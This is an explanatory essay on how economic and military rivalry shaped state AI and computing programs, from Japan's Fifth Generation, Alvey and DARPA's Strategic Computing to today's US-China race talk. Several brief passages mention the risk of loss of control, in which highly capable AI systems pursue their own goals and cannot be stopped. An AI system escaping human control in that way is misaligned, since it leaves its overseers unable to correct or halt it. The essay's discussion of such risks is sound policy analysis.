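# How economic competition has shaped state-funded AI programs and their attention to safety

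## What is a competitiveness-driven computing program, and what does safety mean inside one?

Since the early 1980s, governments have funded computing and artificial intelligence (AI) through large research programs in which ministries, universities and companies work for several years toward agreed technical goals. Ministers have had to justify spending taxpayers' money on work that companies might do themselves, and they have often pointed to a foreign rival, such as Japan in the 1980s or China today. A competitiveness-driven program is one that rests mainly on this justification.

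Two British programs show how the reasons for state funding can differ. On April 28, 1983, Patrick Jenkin, the Secretary of State for Industry, told the House of Commons that the government would support the Alvey Programme, a five-year research effort in advanced information technology. He traced the idea to the industry's concern at "the increasing threat of overseas competition" and said its central purpose was to create new products that British firms could sell on world markets (Hansard, 1983). In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most capable AI models for the government, backed the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems to the goals that people give them. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) quotes the project's backers as arguing that present methods of training and controlling AI are "likely insufficient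 for the systems of tomorrow". That would be a problem whichever country built the systems. AlgorithmWatch objects that such long-term worries crowd out democratic governance, environmental limits and corporate accountability.

Competitiveness framing means justifying a public program mainly by the need to keep up with or beat a rival country or its firms. Jenkin's statement is a clear example. The minister Kenneth Baker used the same framing a year later, when he moved that the House back the European research program ESPRIT because it would strengthen the "technological competitiveness" of Europe's computer industry (Hansard, 1984).

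Race framing is a stronger version, in which there is a finish line and the first to reach it gains a decisive advantage. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race". In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out that the plan likens the contest to the space race, which ended with the Moon landing. They see no such endpoint in AI, because knowledge leaks to competitors. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

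The best argument that the AI race has a finish line is that AI might improve itself, so that a small lead would compound. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that the use of AI coding agents in AI engineering may be an early stage of this process, which could give one state a decisive lead very quickly. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, and limits on hardware and electricity, to let competitors catch up.

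Officials can describe AI development as a race even if no other country is racing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the US-China race for dominance largely a fiction, because a race needs two competitors trying to win and the stronger versions of the idea come almost entirely from the West. Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, American officials could still set goals and deadlines as though China were racing.

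### Market share, military advantage and foreign suppliers

"Competitiveness" covers at least three reasons for spending public money. A government may want higher sales for its national firms at home and abroad, better weapons and intelligence than a rival has, or a supply of chips and software that it can count on even if foreign suppliers cut it off. AI capacity that a state owns or controls for this last purpose is now called "sovereign AI". A program can serve one of these aims and fail another. A domestic chip plant that loses money does little for market share but may be very useful in an embargo, and a weapon can outclass the enemy's while depending on imported parts.

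In practice officials and firms mix the three. Sematech was a consortium of American chip makers that the US government helped to fund from the late 1980s. Glickman, in *AI and Tech Industrial Policy*, describes how industry lobbyists, faced with Japanese competition, presented their shrinking market share as a national security problem that called for urgent state action. The Defense Department also worried about supply, fearing that critical technology would end up "in the hands of foreigners". In 1995 Craig Fields, a former director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, told a White House forum, "We cannot quite tell the difference between peace and war." He counted trade among the forms of aggression.

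Economic and security interests are still mixed in AI policy. In PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race*, a summary of their study, Stefka Schmid and colleagues report that these interests are combined with a desire for status. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment…* (2026) warns that states seeking security and self-reliance may build "sovereign" sets of technology that are incompatible with one another.

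### Do nations compete at all?

The economist Paul Krugman (1994) argues in *Competitiveness* that it is a mistake to think countries compete as companies do. A company that cannot pay its workers and suppliers goes out of business, but a country has no such bottom line. Coca-Cola and Pepsi are almost pure rivals, whereas the big industrial countries are each other's main customers and suppliers, so growth in Japan need not make Americans poorer.

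Krugman then checked this against Commerce Department figures. If foreign competition were dragging down American living standards, the United States would have to sell its exports ever more cheaply, and what Americans could buy would grow more slowly than what they produced. The department measured output with real gross national product (GNP) and purchasing power with "command GNP", which values exports by the imports they pay for. From 1959 to 1973, output per hour grew 1.85 percent a year and purchasing power per hour 1.87 percent. From 1973 to 1990, the rates were 0.73 and 0.65 percent. Growth in purchasing power slowed by 1.22 percentage points, and slower productivity growth at home accounted for 1.12 of them. Foreign competition could account for less than a tenth of the slowdown.

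That arithmetic concerns a whole economy, while the case for a computing program usually concerns a few industries in it. Borrus, Tyson and Zysman (1984) had made that case ten years earlier in *Creating Advantage*. Textbook trade theory assumed perfect competition and costs that do not fall with scale. In high technology, they argued, unit costs fall as a firm produces more and learns from it, so a government that shelters its firms until they are large can bring their costs below those of foreign rivals. Some subsidies also have effects that outlast them, because they leave behind laboratories, factories and distribution networks, and then the market "does not revert to its original form, like an elastic band". They concluded that the standard presumption in favor of free markets was an unreliable guide in these industries, not that intervention is always right.

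On the military side, Borrus and Zysman (1990), in *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security*, warned that relative economic decline and failing technological leadership would soon undermine American power. Krugman had little objection to that kind of claim, since he granted that countries always compete for status and power. *The 'dangerous obsession' with cost competitiveness*, a later article, argues that policymakers never understood competitiveness quite as he assumed.

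Krugman's objection therefore applies mainly to programs that promise general prosperity through market share, and barely applies to those that promise weapons or secure supplies. The 1984 argument depends on a lasting advantage, and chips may differ from AI models in whether they provide one. Arbel and Tokson accept that a few countries have held leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-printing machines for decades, because these depend on factories, capital and know-how that is hard to write down. AI methods spread through published papers, public access to models and researchers who change jobs. A subsidy for chip making is therefore more likely to have a lasting effect than a subsidy for being first with a model.

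### Safety and security

Safety means preventing harm from a system's own failures or behavior, from accidents to loss of human control. Security means preventing harm from people who attack or misuse a system, for example by hacking it or using it to make weapons. If a railway signal turns green while a train is standing on the line ahead, that is a safety failure if a programming error caused it and a security failure if an intruder did. The passengers are in the same danger either way, but the engineers have different jobs, because a programming error stays where it is until someone finds it, while an intruder looks for another way in.

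Computing programs have had to deal with several kinds of harm under the name of safety or something close to it. One is unreliable software, which is most serious in safety-critical systems, such as railway signals or flight control computers, whose failure could kill or injure people. Software engineering was one of Alvey's four fields of research. Chip manufacturing can also harm workers' health, because the plants use toxic gases and solvents. Misuse, such as using a system to design a weapon, is a security problem by the definitions above, because the system may be working exactly as its makers intended. Governments have nevertheless often assigned it to bodies with "safety" in their names. The newest concern is loss of control, in which AI systems much more intelligent than people pursue their own goals and nobody can stop them. Rendall and colleagues treat this as separate from two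 dangers already familiar to students of arms races, being overtaken by a rival and setting off a war.

National security adds to the confusion because it has yet another meaning, a state's power to withstand its rivals. This is usually what politicians weigh against safety. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, ordered AI into a range of military systems and, as quoted by Arbel and Tokson, said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) rejects that trade-off on national security grounds. Abiri expects weaker rules to bring more cyberattacks and disinformation soon, easier access to biological weapons later, and eventually systems that nobody can control. By the definitions above, only the last of these is clearly a safety problem, and the others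 are mostly security problems. An official can therefore strengthen AI security while doing little for safety, so it matters what a government means when it replaces one word with the other. Both Britain and the United States removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025.

### How a justification could affect safety

Officials whose task is to beat a rival will tend to write goals that the rival shares, such as faster chips or larger sales, and to include safety if it helps them win, as it sometimes does. Jenkin described Alvey's fields as technologies in which British industry had to hold and improve its place in world markets, and better software could qualify on commercial grounds alone. Arbel and Tokson would go further and define American leadership in AI as having the safest and most reliable systems as well as the most capable.

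Programs are often measured by milestones, the technical targets with dates that they promise their funders. It is easier to set such a target for processing speed than for preventing accidents. Funding rules can also act as a measure. The Alvey committee had proposed that the state pay 90 percent of the cost of some industrial projects, but Jenkin refused and set 50 percent for all of them, so that companies would have enough of their own money at stake to keep the work relevant to the market. This is a sensible test of commercial value, but research that mainly protects people who are not customers will do badly on it. Krugman noticed a similar tilt in American guidelines for supporting research that served competitiveness. They favored manufacturers, who face foreign competition, over services, where most Americans worked.

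It also matters who runs the program. Jenkin planned a directorate of people from industry, reporting to a small board of industrialists. Bob Cryer, a Labour member, asked whether the board would have financial interests in the industry. Krugman gives the example of the Clinton administration, which put Ira Magaziner in charge of health care reform. Magaziner was a consultant whose earlier work was almost all about international competition, and the large task force that followed included hardly any recognized health care experts. Krugman allows that other things played a part, including Magaziner's long friendship with the Clintons.

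Finally, a program's justification affects who can object to it and how hard it is to do so. Vice President JD Vance raised the prospect that a pause in AI development for the sake of safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." A critic who wants slower work then has to answer the charge that it would risk that outcome. Arbel and Tokson complain that talk of a race cuts short the cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to medicines, power plants and cars. In 1983 members of Parliament questioned Jenkin freely and from all sides, but in most of their objections they took the contest for granted, saying that the government had been slow, that it was offering too little, or that multinationals would carry the results abroad.

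Economic competition does not have to work against safety. Krugman recalls that fear of the Soviet Union helped secure funding for American highways and science teaching in the 1950s, as well as for bomb shelters. Safety researchers could similarly point to a rival country when arguing for funding.

### Why cause is hard to prove

Researchers cannot observe the same program under a different justification. If a plan justified by competition with Japan contains little about risk, the reason might be that competition, a military sponsor, or the period, since few people in 1983 worried about losing control of AI.

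The stated reason for a program may not be the real one, either. Congress approved DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 after warnings about Japan's Fifth Generation project, a state program in AI and new kinds of computer. But according to the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, whom Glickman quotes, DARPA's managers had visited Japan and come back convinced that the Japanese were far behind. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, later admitted using the threat anyway: "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies." The threat helped DARPA get the money, but it may have had little influence on what the managers did with it.

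Companies and governments that already dislike regulation also have good reason to present AI as a race, so that dislike may be the cause of both the race framing and the thin safety rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies emphasizing the contest with China in newspaper ads, white papers and congressional hearings.

A program may have had a rival and neglected safety without the rivalry causing the neglect. Stronger evidence comes from comparing a single agency before and after its justification changed, or two programs that one country ran in the same years for different reasons. The best evidence is a document in which an official gives the rival as the reason for dropping a safety measure. Even with such evidence doubts remain. For example, a change in an agency's justification tends to come with a new government, which changes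 much else as well.

### The programs

The four programs of the 1980s each had a sponsor, a budget and an end date, which makes them easier to compare than recent AI policies, whose funding is spread across many agencies. For Alvey, the state's share of the budget is Jenkin's 1983 estimate, and the closing date is from the official schedule, as given in Keliher's *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (1987). The Sematech sum is the federal commitment that Glickman reports.

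| Program | Years | Public sponsor | Rival | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | Ministry of International Trade and Industry | US computer industry | About ¥54 billion |
| Strategic Computing Initiative (United States) | 1983–1993 | DARPA | Japan, in the case made to Congress | About $1 billion |
| Alvey Programme (Britain) | 1983–1988 | Department of Industry, with the education and defense ministries | Japan above all, also the United States and continental Europe | About £200 million of a planned £350 million |
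| Sematech (United States) | 1987–1996, the period of federal support | DARPA, alongside member companies | Japan | About $500 million committed |

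## What did Japan's Fifth Generation project aim at, and how did its rivals read it?

In April 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer that would reason with stored knowledge as well as calculate. A committee under Tohru Moto-oka, a professor at the University of Tokyo, had been planning it since 1979. The industry grouped computers into four generations by their parts: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips. Nearly all of these machines carried out their instructions one at a time. The fifth generation would also use dense chips, but about a thousand processors would work at once to draw conclusions from facts and rules.

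MITI set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to run the project. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who came from a government laboratory, led its research and began with about forty engineers, all under 35, on loan from the big computer companies. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the full scale as around 100 young engineers and ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. The stages and budgets below come from a history by project researcher Koichi Furukawa, passed on to American readers in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993). The final stage includes an extra year that MITI added for evaluation and improvements.

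| Stage | Fiscal years | Task | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–1984 | Basic technologies | About ¥8 billion |
| Intermediate | 1985–1988 | Small and medium-sized subsystems | About ¥22 billion |
| Final | 1989–1992 | A complete prototype | About ¥25 billion |

### Logic programming and inference machines

In most programming languages the programmer writes a list of commands. In logic programming the programmer writes down facts and rules and then asks a question, and the machine searches for an answer that follows from them. ICOT began with Prolog, a logic programming language that grew out of work by Alain Colmerauer in Marseille and Robert Kowalski in London. A complete Prolog program can be three lines long:

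```
parent(hana, ken).
parent(ken, yumi).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines give the facts that Hana is a parent of Ken and that Ken is a parent of Yumi. The last line gives the rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. If a user asks who Yumi's grandparent is, the machine uses the rule to split the question into two smaller ones. It first looks for any parent and child, and finds Hana and Ken. It then checks whether Ken is a parent of Yumi, finds that he is, and answers "Hana".

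That took three steps, and in each the machine matched a question to a fact or a rule. Each step is a logical inference, and ICOT measured its machines in logical inferences per second, or LIPS. Gaines's *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* reports that the first machine ran at 30,000 LIPS in December 1983. At that speed it could answer about 10,000 questions about Yumi's family every second. The planners wanted the final prototype to reach between 100 million and 1 billion LIPS. LIPS measures only speed, so a machine scores just as well when its rules are wrong.

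If the program held thousands of families, many processors could search different ones at the same time. Prolog didn't support this because it tries possibilities in a fixed order. Kazunori Ueda at ICOT therefore designed a new language, Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC), in which each rule has a test called a guard. The processors can test several rules at once, and when one passes, the machine commits to it and drops the others. ICOT based KL1, the programming language of its parallel machines, on GHC, and Furukawa considered GHC the project's most important achievement.

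### What the planners wanted

The Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC, 1982), which had hosted Moto-oka's committee, published an English summary of the plan. It begins with four social needs that the computers of the 1990s should meet. Productivity had risen in factories but hardly at all in farming, fishing, distribution and public services. Japan had to save energy. Its population was aging quickly, so medical and welfare costs were rising while the workforce shrank. It also had to "meet international competition" and contribute to international cooperation. The planners wrote that Japan had little land or oil but had an educated workforce, and they wanted to make information a resource on a par with food and energy.

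They also thought that Japan, now an economic power, no longer needed to chase richer countries and should set its own goals. Leadership in computing would give it "bargaining power" and let it meet an international duty to invest in research. S. Okamatsu, who directed electronics policy at MITI, told a conference in Tokyo in October 1981 that the ministry's policy so far had been to catch up by developing technologies after foreigners had announced them. The new project was a complete departure from that policy.

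Ehud Shapiro, a logic programming researcher who visited ICOT in 1982, wrote at the time that the project should raise Japan's prestige and refute the accusation that the country only exploited knowledge from abroad. Shapiro (1992) quoted that passage ten years later, when MITI asked him back to evaluate the results. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, also saw a practical motive. He wrote in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (McCarthy, 1983) that many people, including many Japanese, thought the country relied too heavily on imported science to keep its self-respect or to go on growing as fast as before.

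### How Americans and Europeans read the plan

MITI showed its plans to foreign researchers at the 1981 conference, and the foreign speakers interpreted them differently. Norbert Szyperski, who chaired a West German computing research center, called the name "fifth generation" a very good marketing idea. He could not believe that Japanese companies would wait ten years to bring out challenging products, and he suspected that they were already developing what the goals described. A speaker from IBM's research division saw the project as high-risk basic research, parts of which would fail.

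The more alarming view reached the public through *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World* (1983), by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck. Feigenbaum, of Stanford University, was a leading builder of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to problems in fields such as chemistry and medicine. He had lectured at the Tokyo conference and knew the project well. McCorduck had written a history of AI. They argued that this kind of work, which they called knowledge engineering, would dominate computing by the 1990s, and that America was in deep trouble unless it organized a systematic effort to compete. Their magazine text *The fifth generation* (1984) opens with Sun Tzu's *The Art of War* and its lessons on knowledge as a source of power.

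In his review of the book, McCarthy agreed that knowledge engineering would become more important and that American industry had serious weaknesses. But he complained that Western computer scientists were using the project to spur on their governments in "apocalyptic language", as though only one country's computer industry could survive. He had several reasons to doubt this race framing. ICOT's forty people were a tiny part of Japanese computer research. He thought building parallel machines for logic programming was straightforward engineering and would probably succeed, but the larger goal of intelligent machines needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT, he was told that "no-one" was working on giving programs common sense, which was his own field.

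Much of the alarm also came from confusing the Fifth Generation with a separate supercomputer project, and much of the press coverage lumped the two together. MITI had started the supercomputer project in January 1982, with six computer companies, to build a machine capable of 10 billion arithmetic operations a second. Gaines explains that this was the project that could threaten American supercomputer makers such as Cray. The Fifth Generation machines were for processing knowledge, and the only comparable products occupied a small, specialist market.

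Gaines nevertheless found a commercial logic in the Fifth Generation plan. In 1984 the chip industry made about 25 chips for every person on Earth, and he expected a growing surplus that only consumers could absorb. Consumers would not buy computers that were hard to use, he argued, so Japan needed machines that understood speech and ordinary language. The plan's emphasis on ease of use fits this argument, as does the fact that a man from the electronics company Matsushita chaired ICOT's committee on social needs. But Gaines inferred this motive, and the planners did not mention a chip surplus among their reasons.

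Justified or not, alarm about the project led the United States to start the Strategic Computing Initiative and Britain to start Alvey. Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, treats the episode as a forerunner of today's contest between the United States and China. In an earlier article, Garvey points out that the project planned no commercial products, but that many American experts still portrayed it as an economic threat.

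### Results and verdicts

By 1989 ICOT had narrowed its ambitions. Its planners had wanted computers that could converse in everyday language, but Fuchi told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the main goal was now parallel processing and the related programming rather than language comprehension. ICOT demonstrated a 16-processor machine in the United States, and the Japanese said a 64-processor version was too heavy to bring. Cusumano (1989), in *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology*, found the hardware one or two years behind schedule. Many Japanese laboratories owned ICOT's earlier single-user machines, but few researchers outside the project seemed to use them. A panel of American experts who had examined the work up to 1987 was more favorable. It praised ICOT's "superb software engineering design work" but worried that the project relied so heavily on logic programming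 and did little with neural networks, the basis of today's AI.

ICOT finished its parallel inference machines in time for a last conference in June 1992. The machines reached 100 million LIPS, the lower end of the target range. Furukawa expected that with the chips of about 2000, a machine filling a large cabinet could reach the upper end, a billion. The researchers had also written an operating system, PIMOS, almost entirely in KL1, and trial programs for chip design, genetics, legal reasoning and proving theorems. MITI decided to give the software away.

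The ministry invited foreign specialists to judge the work. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, called it "an outstanding success". Many researchers had thought logic was too slow for practical computing and unsuited to programs such as operating systems, which must keep track of changing conditions. Bibel thought ICOT had disproved both objections. Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, also called it a major success, although some of the hopes for speech processing had been too ambitious. He thought the most valuable part was the original plan, because it had brought Japan's experts together, built a consensus among them and gathered ideas from around the world.

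In *ICOT Evaluation Report*, Tick (1992) singled out the people ICOT had trained. Engineers from rival companies had worked side by side, used e-mail, published abroad and earned an unusual number of doctorates, and several had become professors. Tick noted that most other foreign evaluators saw the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the main failure. Ordinary microprocessors had improved so quickly that machines built specially for logic had little advantage left.

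Shapiro was the most critical of the four, and he also criticized the workshop. He compared it to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" in which the "Logic Programming Mafia" pressed two MITI officials to keep ICOT alive. Most speakers admired GHC and PIMOS and thought the hardware less important, and some called the spending on it a mistake. The software ran only on ICOT's own machines, so few outsiders could try it. Shapiro accepted that ICOT had met its technical goals, but its trial programs had shown only that the approach was practical, not better than the alternatives. He blamed this partly on ICOT writing them in an artificial setting, without people who needed them.

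All four had long-standing ties to the field or the project. Tick had worked at ICOT, and Bibel, who had lectured at its founding conference, conceded that others might consider his judgment biased. Their praise is therefore weaker evidence than their complaints, which went against their interests.

The newspapers were harsher. On June 5, 1992, the New York Times ran a story headlined "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation", which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. Its reporter wrote that the project was "fizzling to a close" after $400 million, without reaching many of its ambitious goals or producing technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The industry had moved in another direction since 1982, and Japan's patience, usually a strength, had become a liability. Fuchi remarked that critics had called the project reckless ten years earlier and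 now complained that it had fallen short of its grand goals.

Bibel explained the disagreement by the different standards people applied. An accountant would check the results against the list of targets, a journalist would compare them with public expectations, an economist would look for economic effects, and a scientist would ask what would be missing if the project had never happened. ICOT did well on the core technical targets, but the economic effect so far was, in Bibel's words, "probably close to zero". Public expectations had grown out of all proportion, which Bibel blamed partly on the planners. For political reasons, they had put a grand vision of knowledge engineering into their first report, and the public mistook it for a list of final targets. Western governments and newspapers had exaggerated the threat in 1982, and because it had not come true by 1992, the project looked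 even more like a failure.

### Was competitiveness never the goal?

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue in *Japan's technology policy* that strengthening Japan's industrial competitiveness "was never the goal" of the Fifth Generation project. They say its main aim was publicly funded basic research for the benefit of the international community, and conclude that the project succeeded by that measure.

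The 1982 summary of the Fifth Generation project lists international competition among the four social needs it was meant to address. The planners also expected the project to help Japan's computer industry develop more creative technology and to make struggling industries more efficient. Okamatsu told the Tokyo conference that Japan, with 113 million people on limited land, had to support itself through technology.

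There is much better evidence that competitiveness was not the main goal. Furukawa recalled that the planners were discussing a move away from improving industrial competitiveness by catching up and toward "worldwide scientific contributions". MITI's dealings with the companies also suggest this. It had proposed a budget about twice as large as the final one, with private firms contributing, but Cusumano reports that they declined to pay anything. They saw no immediate commercial use for the research, and because their engineers would work in shared laboratories toward common targets, no firm could easily use the money for its own purposes. MITI went ahead without their money, and eight companies sent researchers at the government's expense. In Britain, by contrast, Jenkin made firms pay half the cost of Alvey's industrial projects.

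ICOT also behaved more like a research institute than a tool of trade competition. It held open conferences in English, welcomed foreign visitors and sold no licenses for its technology. Shapiro's 1982 report mentions a plan to share the results internationally, so the free release of the software in 1992 was not just a way to dispose of an unwanted product. Foreigners still had some grounds for suspicion. At the 1981 conference Jacques-Louis Lions, who headed the French computing institute INRIA, asked whether a country that cooperated with Japan would receive all the results, including those close to industrial use. Okamatsu promised only that Japan would regularly release information in some form.

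Competitiveness was therefore one of several aims, and a distant one. The planners cared more about prestige and ending Japan's dependence on foreign ideas, though they hoped industry would eventually benefit. Nakamura and Shibuya, who were answering critics of the project's commercial failure, had a good case but overstated it.

### Risk in the plans

The planners briefly discussed risk in 1982. They argued that malfunctions would do more damage as computers entered more areas of society, so high reliability was "an absolute requisite". They wanted machines to detect and repair their own faults and to prevent "the danger of a runaway computer", with the help of devices against malfunction and improved machine intelligence. Since the passage is about malfunctions, "runaway computer" probably means a faulty program that nobody can stop, not a machine with aims of its own. The planners expected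 greater intelligence to make computers safer, whereas many AI researchers now fear it will make them more dangerous. As separate security measures, the planners asked for protection of secrets and built-in defenses against computer crime and unauthorized use.

The goals ICOT measured itself by did not include safety or security. Furukawa gives the goals as a number of processors and a speed in logical inferences per second, with no figure for how often the machines might fail. The closest the research came to safety was checking programs for errors. The planners had wanted languages that made it easier to prove a program correct, and ICOT built theorem provers and a computer-aided proof system. Shapiro, Bibel and Tick assessed languages, hardware, speed and training in 1992, and only Bibel mentioned reliability, as an advantage of writing software in logic.

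C. Read, who directed a research organization owned by the major British banks and advised Margaret Thatcher on information technology, raised concerns in a personal capacity on the last day of the 1981 conference. He warned that governments and companies were using data about people in ways that threatened their liberty, and that computers could make surveillance dangerously efficient. He favored some deliberate inefficiency in the bureaucracy as a protection. He also feared mass unemployment, since people who lost jobs in services would have nowhere else to find work. Read wanted studies of the technology's proper uses to run alongside the engineering, and new laws to follow quickly. He had "grave reservations" about the whole plan if only the engineering went ahead.

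Okamatsu called computer security a major challenge. He said that government studies of privacy rules were under way and that unemployment, though not yet serious in Japan, deserved attention. But he treated these as tasks for MITI's wider policy, to be handled alongside the project rather than within it. He also warned against letting slow social science hold back computer technology. His example was the strict regulation of communication lines, which he wanted to loosen.

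As he closed the conference, Moto-oka gave the official explanation for leaving such matters out. He took the main criticism to be that the planners had neglected what the computers would be used for, and he agreed that this was a very important question. He said they lacked the resources to broaden the project, and did not mention America or any need to hurry. The excuse is believable, because MITI was then arguing with the Ministry of Finance over each year's funding.

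## How did the US Strategic Computing Initiative set its goals, and how did it answer warnings about risk?

In September 1982, five months after Japan started the Fifth Generation project, Robert Kahn, who ran the DARPA office that funded computer science, drafted a proposal for an American program in chips, fast computers and AI. He thought all three fields were ready for a big advance and that tight budgets in the 1970s had left university researchers with more capacity than money. He asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years, on top of what DARPA already spent on computing. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, show that successive drafts changed a good deal in what they promised and which rival they named.

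DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, liked the idea but doubted that he could sell it. Members of Congress and their aides had told him that a request of that size needed a clear, hard-hitting case. Cooper wanted to say which new weapons the money would buy, and by when. Kahn thought nobody could know that in advance. He liked to compare research to the expedition of Lewis and Clark, who crossed the American West in the early 1800s and would not have needed to go if they could have described what they would find. Kahn's colleagues complained that Cooper, who had run a NASA space center, wanted to manage research like the Moon program, with a fixed destination and a date for every step.

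Cooper gradually got his way. In May 1983 Kahn produced a second version with military uses and many numerical targets, but Cooper still found it too technical. When Kahn went into the hospital for surgery that September, Cooper gave the rewrite to Lynn Conway, a computer scientist known for her work on chip design who had joined DARPA the month before. Conway took a small team to a contractor's offices in Virginia, cut the number of topics and put the military uses first. Kahn thought the result "inflammatory", but agreed to supply the missing milestones on condition that the document name no author.

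To set dates for the plan's milestones, Kahn asked experts around the country what their fields could achieve in five or ten years with enough money. Most of them were researchers DARPA already funded, so the milestones were forecasts by people who hoped to receive funding to meet them.

### Japan for Congress, the Soviet Union for the Pentagon

Kahn's first draft cited competition with Japan to justify the level of spending. He wrote that the Japanese intended to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology. Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in memory chips within a decade, and he called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". The May 1983 draft replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the outside threat, although Kahn still described the work as "a fifth generation activity".

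DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, the version sent to Congress and dated October 28, 1983, names neither the Soviet Union nor Japan. The planners wrote of defending the United States against "massed forces", which in 1983 almost certainly meant the Soviet Union and its allies. They also promised access to "enormous new commercial markets" if the country competed aggressively, which pointed to Japan. Their stated goal was to build a base of machine intelligence that would increase both national security and economic strength.

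Fear of Japanese competition had most of its effect in Congress. Edward Feigenbaum, whose book had spread the alarm about the Fifth Generation, told a House committee that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing" and recommended DARPA as one of the agencies that could respond to Japan. Many computer scientists mocked him as Chicken Little, but legislators were impressed. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a leading staffer on the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. He reminded Cooper what had happened to American car makers and urged him to spend substantially more than the $50 million he was requesting for the first year.

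Cooper, who did not share this fear, later said he had gone to Japan specifically to gather material for the argument. Roland and Shiman conclude that the argument about Japan did the most to sell the program to Congress and was the one Kahn and Cooper believed least. Congress approved the program in a defense spending act that President Reagan signed on December 8, 1983.

The Soviet Union mattered more inside the administration. According to War on the Rocks, Reagan had come to office wanting to challenge it by unleashing free enterprise. Richard DeLauer, Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, saw the program as part of the Cold War effort, though Japan's Fifth Generation project worried him too. Cooper, Kahn and Conway ordered the priorities differently again for computer researchers, putting money for basic technology first, staying ahead of Japan second, and military products last. The researchers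 doubted many of the promises but welcomed the funds. "Strategic Computing is already a success," one of them said at a 1985 conference. "We've got the money."

The rivalry with Japan seems to have affected the program's size and timing more than its content. Kahn chose the fields because he thought they were ready to advance, and Cooper added weapons because Congress and the generals would pay for them. Beating Japan in the computer market would have required other measures, such as help for American chip makers.

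### The pyramid and its three applications

DARPA drew the plan as a stack of layers that became known as the pyramid. The bottom layer was the equipment every researcher would need: computer networks, research machines and a service that turned chip designs into working chips. The second layer was chips, some made of silicon and some of gallium arsenide, which stands up better to radiation. The third was computers with many processors working at once. The fourth was AI software for vision, speech, natural language and expert systems. The top layer was three military applications.

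All three applications used expert systems, which stored their knowledge as rules of the form "if this, then that". An aircraft system might have the rule "if hydraulic pressure is falling and the pump is running normally, suspect a leak". A rule "fires" when the program checks it against the situation and acts on it. DARPA's planners therefore stated many of their targets as a number of rules and a number of firings per second. Like Japan's inferences per second, these figures measure size and speed, not whether the rules are right.

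| Application | What it would do | Software it would drive | Scale the planners expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Scout up to 50 km across country without a crew, identify targets and report back | Vision, expert systems | 6,500 rules firing 7,000 times a second |
| Pilot's associate | Take over cockpit chores, spot failures early and advise on tactics | Speech, expert systems | Several thousand rules for monitoring basic flight systems alone |
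| Battle management for an aircraft carrier group | Show the enemy's position, guess its intentions, simulate possible responses and write the orders | Natural language, expert systems | 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second |

Kahn expected progress to move up the pyramid, with better chips making better machines possible, and so on to uses that nobody could yet foresee. In the published plan, DARPA reversed the direction and explained that applications would "pull" the technology. The vehicle's need to see would determine what the vision software had to do, the software would determine how fast the computers had to be, and the computers would determine what kind of chips to make.

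Roland and Shiman point out that the people building the applications had to start designing at once, for technology that did not yet exist. If the researchers could be relied on to deliver it on schedule, the research was not very ambitious. If they could not, the designers would have to use parts already on the market, and the applications would not drive any advances in technology.

The budget reflected Kahn's priorities more than the sales pitch did. DARPA planned to spend $50 million in fiscal year 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986. Of this, $48 million, or about 16 percent, would go to the three applications, more than half to chips, machines and software, and most of the rest to shared equipment. Spending on the applications was to rise quickly in the late 1980s. The planners estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. The eventual total of about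 $1 billion was more than Kahn's office had spent in its first two decades.

### The land vehicle

The planners described an imaginary scouting mission in which a vehicle would plan a route from a digital map, drive at up to 60 kilometers an hour, steer around obstacles, and correct its position by recognizing landmarks. On arrival it would look for targets and send back a report.

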